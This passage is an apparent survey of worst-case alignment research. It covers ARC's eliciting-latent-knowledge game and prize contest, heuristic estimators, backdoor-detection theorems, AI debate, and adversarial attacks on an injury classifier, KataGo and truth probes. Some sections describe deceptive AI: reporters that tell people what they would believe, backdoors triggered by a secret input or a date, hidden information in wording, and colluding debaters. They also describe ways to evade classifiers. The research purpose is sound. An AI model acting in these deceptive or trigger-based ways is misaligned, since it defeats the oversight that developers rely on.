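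By the end, they were no longer sure whether ELK was fundamentally difficult or whether particular proposals just had technical faults. The simplest counterexample, that nothing in training favors the translator, no longer worked against several of their techniques. The breaker still won each round, but its later counterexamples required more assumptions about the predictor, the people and the training questions.

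### How far the game resembles proof

The builder claims that a strategy produces an honest reporter in every test case. As in mathematics, one counterexample refutes such a claim, but repeated failure to find one does not prove it.

The breaker's victories are also weaker than counterexamples in mathematics. In the first round, the breaker showed that the human simulator fits the data as well as the direct translator does, and that the builder had no argument for expecting training to produce one rather than the other, but did not show that training would produce the simulator. This refutes the builder's reasons for thinking the strategy safe in every case, but the strategy might still work. Someone who wants a guarantee can reasonably reject it on that basis, but the result is little evidence of how often it would fail.

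Most moves in the game are also informal. Christiano and colleagues rarely specify an algorithm or a test case completely, and they defend this by comparing themselves to a mathematician who writes an informal proof but believes it could be made formal. Either player may ask for more precision at any time, and if a vague counterexample can't be made precise, they treat that as a failure to learn from. The Game of Life example shows how precise they can be when they try, but it still rests on assumptions about how resource requirements grow, and no machine checks the result. They say the game plays a role for them like that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones, and they think it is very hard to make reliable progress without something like it.

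The report also acknowledges earlier work at MIRI. It says that readers who think ELK is important should give MIRI's researchers significant credit, because they were interested in ontology identification long before the report. A footnote cites Yudkowsky's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* (2015) as related to the report's method. The report lists three differences: its authors are more concerned with the daily process of research than with the philosophy behind it, they are more willing to use weird counterexamples, and they do not claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. The report does not present the game as a successor to MIRI's proof programme.

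### Forecasts and the prize contest

Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the authors' whole picture of the problem. As a group, the authors expected to move significantly towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard by the end of 2022. According to a reply beneath the announcement, MIRI was quite sceptical that a worst-case solution exists.

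Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that would force the breaker to find a new counterexample, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. The post listed nine features, gathered from the counterexamples found so far, of a hostile world that entrants had to assume. For instance, the predictor may be arbitrarily large but have a short description, and it may be possible to foresee what people will believe before the truth is settled. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another. ARC advised them to expect a breaker who assumes that the model will do whatever scores best in training.

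By mid-January ARC had 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists awards totalling $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 prize, and ARC had a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

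Sam Marks, who had won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world does. A thief could raise a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, halving the time at each attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. It differs little from the ninth, but the human simulator switches from reporting the theft to denying it. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" hardly changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly for this predictor.

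The most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The human simulator discards most of what the predictor has computed, so its answers should help less. ARC first replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. When entrants restricted the wording and required consistent answers, ARC replied that a reporter could still hide information in its account of things people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC acknowledged that this second reply depended on a substantial further assumption about the world, so it awarded the proposals prizes.

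A third group of entrants wanted to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. An honest reporter for a simple predictor would need only a small update at each step, which matches a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. ARC objected that a predictor may acquire a second, quite different way of modelling the world. The reporter would then need a new set of translation rules, and simulating a person might be easier to add than those rules.

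The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but also by how many explored approaches it had already considered. There may be few simple approaches to find, or the entrants may have been looking in the same places because they had all been asked to study the same report and list of counterexamples. The results are consistent with both explanations. ARC was both breaker and judge, and it admitted that many of its decisions were fuzzy and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

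ELK remained unsolved. A later reviewer on LessWrong called it an open problem but still ranked the announcement among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the field. Another, who had entered the contest, said that most of the value came from seeing the builder–breaker method at work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to pursue the idea that had excited its researchers most in 2021, which was to look at the reasons for a model's predictions. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a version in which one finds the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera, then tests whether the same reason still applies when the AI proposes a new plan. This required a precise account of what a reason is, which the researchers had admitted in 2021 that they did not have.

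## Attempts to replace failure stories with mathematics

ARC lacked a precise account of reasons. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to supply one. They looked for a kind of argument that a machine could check step by step, like a formal proof, but that would yield a best guess instead of a certainty.

### Arguments that new facts can overturn

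Mathematicians already argue like this informally. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², and the expected number of pairs would grow without limit as N grows.

Someone may later find a connection that invalidates such an argument. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, the known connections only raise the estimate by about 30%.

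These estimates rely on the presumption of independence. Anyone who knows the averages of X and Y, and has no reason to think they are related, should guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. A heuristic argument combines this rule with ordinary deduction. Christiano and colleagues imagined a program, the heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical expression and heuristic arguments about it and returns an estimate. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, the estimator returns a number even without any arguments and revises it as arguments come in.

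Suppose a network causes a disaster only if two things happen inside it on the same input. The first happens on one input in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the second on one in 1,000 (10⁻³). With no further argument, the estimator multiplies these probabilities and puts the chance of disaster at 10⁻⁷. If an explanation of the network's wiring then shows that the second happens on half the inputs where the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻⁴ × ½ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 500 times higher.

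At the first rate, a tester would need ten million random inputs on average to see one disaster, and about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing one. At the second rate, the tester would need 20,000 and about 60,000, so it would be easy to test which estimate was right. If the corrected figure had been 10⁻¹², no realistic amount of testing could have settled the question, and the argument would have been the only evidence.

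A heuristic argument that the disaster is rare has to account only for the connections found so far between the two events. This is usually much easier than a proof, which would have to rule out every other connection, including ones nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues doubted that there was reason to expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small networks. They also doubted that people would always be able to understand how a network works, which is the aim of most interpretability research. A heuristic argument could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided a program could use it.

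They listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
3. Once it has received a proof that X is at least zero, it never puts X below zero.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change them either.
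6. If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, follows averages and correlations through a calculation one step at a time, and counts as zero any correlation it does not track. It lacks the third property. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If the program has not tracked the covariance of X and Z, it takes it to be zero, and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

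1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2.

A square can't be negative. In this case, a sensible repair is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which gives 0.42. For more complicated correlations, they had no repair that a computer could carry out in a reasonable time.

Someone can also mislead an estimator with valid heuristic arguments by choosing which ones to present, whereas a valid proof brings its reader closer to the truth no matter who supplies it. Letting two opponents choose the arguments does not always help. Suppose a sum has 300 unknown terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so the total is zero. One side reveals terms equal to 2, the other reveals terms equal to −1, and the estimator counts the rest as zero. After each side has revealed 50 terms, the estimate is 50. In an infinite version that Christiano and colleagues describe, the estimate grows forever although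 the true sum is finite. They thought the problem was confined to badly behaved quantities of this sort, and wrote that the whole project would be in question if it were not.

### What the estimates were for

One intended use was mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's idea of checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. With a formal account of reasons, a program could run this check and flag an unusual reason, even if nobody understood how an AI had faked the picture.

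The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* split this plan into three tasks: defining explanations formally, finding explanations that are specific enough, and checking whether a given output occurs because of a given explanation. ARC considered the second task the main technical risk because it knew of no simple, intuitive reason to think the task was feasible.

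The other use was to estimate the probability of a disastrous output too rare to appear in tests. Such an output may become more likely if circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers might define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some small probability to anything the model could meet in use, and then estimate how often the model would act catastrophically on inputs drawn from it.

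Understanding a model's structure could greatly reduce the computation needed for such estimates. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Developers could then adjust the model to lower the estimate. They would still need a detector that a cleverer model could not fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

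### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating very small probabilities on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random strings of tokens (words or fragments of words) from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish text, and chose target tokens that the model very rarely ranked as the most likely next token. To measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. The methods were limited to 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually have found no input that produced the target token.

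Two of their four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the old one, each success counts as a thousandth of a success. The simpler method adjusted the probability of each token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, using steps adapted from an attack on language models, and could capture effects that depend on several tokens at once.

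The remaining two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity. One fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other applied the presumption of independence. It split the model's internal state just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and paired each sample's first part with every sample's second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, some of which may produce the target token even if no real sample did.

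For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton scored the error as

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7 and one ten times too high about 1.4, so the score penalizes false reassurance more heavily than false alarm. The two kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by the method based on independence. The bell curve method was barely better than giving the same well-chosen guess for every token. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, the simpler one did better on the smaller models and the one using a random walk did better on the larger models, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

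It was awkward for ARC that importance sampling ranked above extrapolation. Importance sampling works by finding inputs that cause the rare output, and a developer who uses it to make that output rarer is in effect doing adversarial training, which already existed. Extrapolation needs no such input, so it might still work when the search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton gave the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. A model that misbehaves only on a secret signal might be similar, but the experiments included no such case.

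The outputs were also single tokens, which a developer could filter out, but the serious worry is about long plans. Later work has still used single tokens and focused on better estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a family of scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into less rare stages and multiplies their probabilities. For instance, five stages with a probability of 1% each would give a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

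### A game with theorems

In the builder–breaker game, people argue about whether a bad model is plausible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a related game precisely enough to prove who wins. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. The game works as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1, from some agreed class of functions.
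2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

The defender sees the whole function, so this tests whether one can recognise an input on which a model is about to behave abnormally. The attacker knows the defender's method but cannot choose the trigger. Without that restriction, the attacker could make the two cases indistinguishable.

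If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. If the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − VC × ε, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in ten million, the defender loses about once in 10,000 games. The defender can achieve this by using other inputs to learn what the function should output on the given one, repeating this several times with fresh samples, and taking a majority vote.

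Defence is harder with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that it is feasible whenever learning the class is feasible, but that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, given two standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that a program can scramble any two circuits that behave identically so that nobody can efficiently tell the results apart. The attacker uses this scrambling to hide the change.

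Defending a decision tree against backdoors takes very little computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, its inputs are uniformly random, and a backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion. To single out so few inputs, the original tree and the altered tree must together apply at least 40 tests to the trigger, so one of them applies at least 20. A random input reaches 20 tests in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The altered tree is therefore almost always the one that applies at least 20 tests to the trigger, and a defender who raises an alarm after 20 tests will rarely be wrong.

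This defence tries no other inputs and only examines how the function reaches its answer, as ARC hoped to do for neural networks. It does not extend easily, for example to logical formulas. Checking for gates that receive an unlikely combination of signals can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

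ARC studied the game as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only while it seems to be in training. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the model is flawed because nothing picks a deceptive AI's trigger at random. They were also dissatisfied with defences based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. However, developers can watch the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot. In the impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient detector that works on every possible network from its weights alone, but not one that also uses the training history.

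### Competing with sampling

ARC's hope depends on the belief that patterns in mathematics do not occur by coincidence. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives ARC's version, that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. The paper also proposes requiring that estimators be unable to predict their own errors.

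In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC stated a precise conjecture of this kind about reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into other strings of 3n bits without losing information. A random circuit will almost certainly turn some string that ends in n zeros into another that ends in n zeros. If a circuit never does this, that seems too unlikely to be an accident. Neyman conjectured that a fast program can recognise every such circuit when given a suitable hint of moderate length, while for 99% of random circuits, no hint would make the program accept.

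The same year, ARC adopted a more practical target. A mechanistic estimator, which works from a network's structure instead of running it on random inputs, should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. Suppose a network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest. Ten thousand random runs will typically estimate its average output to within about 0.005. The estimator has to be at least as accurate in the time those runs would take, with the help of an explanation no larger than roughly the network itself.

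ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates it with a network whose average output a crude argument puts at zero. Suppose the network is run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for the average, while a mechanistic estimator would update only its values for those hundred inputs and keep its estimate for the rest at zero until it had an explanation of why their outputs should also be 1.

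The first version of the target had a loophole, because the explanation could state the answer. In the Alignment Research Center's revised version, the estimator must answer questions drawn at random from a range too large for the explanation to list. Another version requires that a program can find the explanation while the network is training, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense if it avoids a catastrophe.

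By late 2025 ARC had solved some cases in which the object under study is random. These included estimating the share of a sphere that lies on the chosen side of many random planes through its centre, the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent (a quantity similar to the determinant) of a matrix of random plus and minus ones. For simple layered networks with random weights, ARC's algorithm, a form of cumulant propagation, matched sampling in experiments, and ARC had a sketch of a proof. It later launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks. ARC had a partial solution for networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. It expected cumulant propagation to fail on these networks because training can make complicated correlations matter more than simple ones.

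Trained networks are the ones that matter for safety, and even very small ones have proved hard to understand. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, and failed. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposed testing whether someone understands such a model by having them estimate its error rate without sampling, at least as accurately as they could by sampling.

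Christiano left ARC in 2024 and came back in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the aim is to explain why powerful networks behave as they do in training, use the explanations to predict how they will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to train them better. This depends on two assumptions. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant, and thinks that if the work is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

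### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalled that outsiders would ask within minutes what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and that he had no answer.

Matolcsi (2025) wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the objection that worried him most concerns facts a model has merely picked up from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually occur together in its training text. Nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president, so an explanation of the model's output has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, researchers might also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as one, and could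 then miss deception.

Demanding deeper explanations everywhere creates the opposite problem. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for good explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts that matter for deception. Matolcsi knew of no way to direct the program to the right questions.

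Matolcsi also doubted explanations that appeal to goals. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff want to stock them, and nobody could explain a world full of agents without such shortcuts. But the explanation "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the picture. He thought ARC's work might produce useful techniques by accident. He said its researchers usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

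One ARC researcher agreed in the comments that no realistic use of the theory could avoid the problem of brute facts, but expected it to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation. In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC replied at greater length. They wrote that in 2025 ARC had been prepared to accept some logical facts as brute, such as the value of a queen in chess, but that it now intended to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to accept brute facts only about the data, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would not adopt it.

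The reply also dropped the idea of deciding what deserves explanation. A single explanation, about as large as the network, would cover all of the network's learned structure, and the estimator would work out unimportant details by using more computing time. If an AI builds another AI to do its job, ARC no longer promises that the second one will be safe.

These changes answer the criticism that the plan is vague better than the criticism that it is difficult. ARC now has a clear criterion for failure, but it has committed to explaining all the structure of networks with perhaps a trillion parameters. The reply concedes that the plan has become much more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. ARC was stuck on those steps at 432 parameters. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that Matolcsi wrote before much of what is now central to the agenda existed,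 so his account is a poor guide to ARC's current methods, though not to the size of the task.

### Theorems about debate

Other theorists kept a human judge and asked how little the judge would have to check. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who has won. They hoped that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. They showed that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly answer questions far too hard for the judge alone. But the honest side might need an astronomical amount of computation to play perfectly, so the result gave little evidence about AIs that anyone could build.

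*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, removed this requirement for questions that a person could in principle settle by following a long but feasible procedure, with human judgements at some of the steps. In the simplest version, one AI writes out the whole procedure, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the human judge checks only that step. If the procedure has a million steps, the honest AI does about a million steps of work, while the judge makes a small, fixed number of judgements. The honest side can win even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power.

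The guarantee assumes that people judge the individual steps correctly. The theorem also allows judgements that vary at random, as when 70% of people would say yes, but then the final answer must not be too sensitive to small errors in those percentages. A second assumption is that the honest AI can carry out the procedure, but many real arguments do not come with such a procedure. A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing a false claim into a thousand plausible parts, one of which is wrong but cannot feasibly be found. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to identify the wrong step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

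The same three researchers addressed it in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. The estimator can give each of the thousand parts a probability of 99.9%. If the parts are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, so the estimator has cast doubt on the whole argument without finding the flaw.

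An honest prover with a long chain of true steps could lose in the same way. The theorem therefore covers only claims with a stable argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For those claims, an honest prover can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, and an estimator with comparable resources can avoid accepting a false claim. Nobody knows how many important true claims lack a stable argument.

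Both results show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. The guarantee does not apply if training stops at a poor strategy or if a model deliberately plays badly in training. The theorems also assume that the two AIs are trying to beat each other, so they do not cover a pair that cooperates to mislead the judge.

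## Experiments on trained models

A theorem about good strategies does not establish which strategies training will find. Since 2022, researchers have studied worst-case questions directly in trained networks. Some have searched for inputs that make a network fail, and others have tried to recover facts that a network has learned but does not output.

### The injury classifier

Christiano proposed one of the first such projects to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It followed his 2016 plan for learning with catastrophes, which relied on an adversary to search for failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used physical injury in fiction as an artificial catastrophe. One language model continued fan fiction a sentence at a time, and a second model, the classifier, had to block every sentence that introduced an injury. The team hoped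 to meet a worst-case standard over inputs, meaning that the system would never let an injury through, whatever the story.

The team first trained a classifier with 304 million parameters on 166,210 snippets, each with three sentences of story and one of continuation. Contractors had labelled about a tenth of the snippets as injurious. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote snippets that described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, starting with those that lowered it most. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

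Nobody can check every possible story, so the team measured how long a contractor needed to find a failure.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The search time roughly doubled either way, although the figure of 44 minutes is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67.

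An average-case test showed no such difference. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 described an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so the test could not have detected a modest improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the low miss rate to a very strict threshold. The final classifier blocked any snippet it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. The filtering hardly affected story quality. Readers preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

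In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen "well short" of its target and that the tone of its first announcement had given a misleading impression of success. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random snippets or removed the worst failures. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to let it through. The researcher had written both the story and the continuation, so the story generator might never have produced it, but it still counts as a failure under a worst-case standard over inputs.

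Redwood had several explanations. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the snippet, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a character alluding to a throat cut the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on blatant failures. Redwood also updated the model only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. It suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The models were too small to learn even that style well. With the threshold at 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted snippets harmless, although most such snippets described injuries.

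Redwood thought the task was partly to blame, because the classifier could fail simply by not understanding that a passage involved an injury. By contrast, an AI must be highly capable to break into a data centre and feed its operators false data, and it could avoid the catastrophe by not attempting it. Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in 2018 between malign failures and those caused by incompetence. Redwood did not regard the project as a proper negative result, since better choices in training might have changed the outcome, but it concluded that nobody should expect robustness on a hard task while making many mistakes.

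### Superhuman Go programs

Incompetence is a much less convincing explanation for the failures of KataGo. It was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It had learned by playing against itself, so throughout training it faced an opponent that was trying to beat it. An idealised form of this training provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

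The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It started with random weights and trained against early, weaker versions of KataGo before the strongest.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use, and then passed too. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. This stopped the attack and left KataGo about as strong as before.

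Repeating the attack on the patched program exposed a different weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving it open to capture. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without look-ahead. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which made it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. Against the unpatched program, it won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. More search lowered the adversary's win rate but did not remove the weakness.

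The adversaries are poor Go players and lose to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. The ring strategy also worked against other superhuman programs that the adversary had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it to beat such programs without assistance. This suggests that the weakness comes from something the programs share, perhaps the way they learn, rather than from one particular set of weights.

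The opponent's moves are KataGo's inputs, so this is a worst case over inputs. Game theorists measure it by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against that strategy than against perfect play. If the players take each colour equally often, no opponent can average more than 50% against perfect play. The adversary wins 97% of its games, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack would not have given an upper limit, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute the best reply to KataGo.

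The rule about passing stopped the attack it was written for, but a new attack soon followed. Adversarial training did worse, because versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the ring strategy still had the same underlying weakness. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a similar cycle of defences and new attacks across research on adversarial inputs. Chat models have also remained vulnerable to inputs that get past their safeguards.

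### Searching for the truth without labels

Other experiments dealt with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A year after the ELK report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's answers to yes-or-no questions from its internal activity alone. They used no human labels, so a human judge's mistakes could not enter the training data.

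Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It feeds both versions to the model and records the internal activity for each. A probe, here a simple weighted sum of that activity, turns each record into a probability that the statement is true. Write p₊ for the probability of the "yes" version and p₋ for that of the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average of

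[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 50% for everything. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. With one model excluded because it had already been trained on most of the questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards particular words. Probes trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to try to make the models continue the pattern. Most did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on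 that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model evidently still contained the information when its answers got worse.

These are average-case results on questions that people can answer. The ELK report asked for a method that works in the worst case, including on questions that people can't answer. The consistency test falls short of this because it doesn't distinguish the direct translator from the report's human simulator, a reporter that says what a person would believe. Both give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so both pass.

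In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of this objection. If h is any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, a probe can set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe achieves the lowest possible score while reporting only h. The theorem shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that a weighted sum of a real model's activity can express them or that training will find them.

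The researchers therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them had learned to identify the added word with perfect accuracy. The result depended on the probe's random starting values, and only some of the 50 runs found the words.

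A second test was closer to the human simulator. Each prompt said, again at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to report Alice's opinion. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her opinion of the text, and nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts where it differed from the truth. In a model with extra training in following instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice was much more emphatic.

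Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons's observation that a standard statistical method with no consistency condition, applied to the same pairs of statements, does 97–98% as well. Most of the performance seems to come from the pairs, and both methods pick up whatever difference is most prominent in the model's activity. That difference may be truth on one set of prompts and Alice's opinion on another.

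If we treat the probe as the learned model, this is a complete round of the builder–breaker game, ending with an experiment. The breaker described a bad probe that fits the training objective perfectly, and training sometimes produced one. In 2021 the breaker had shown only that nothing ruled out such a reporter.

### Quirky models

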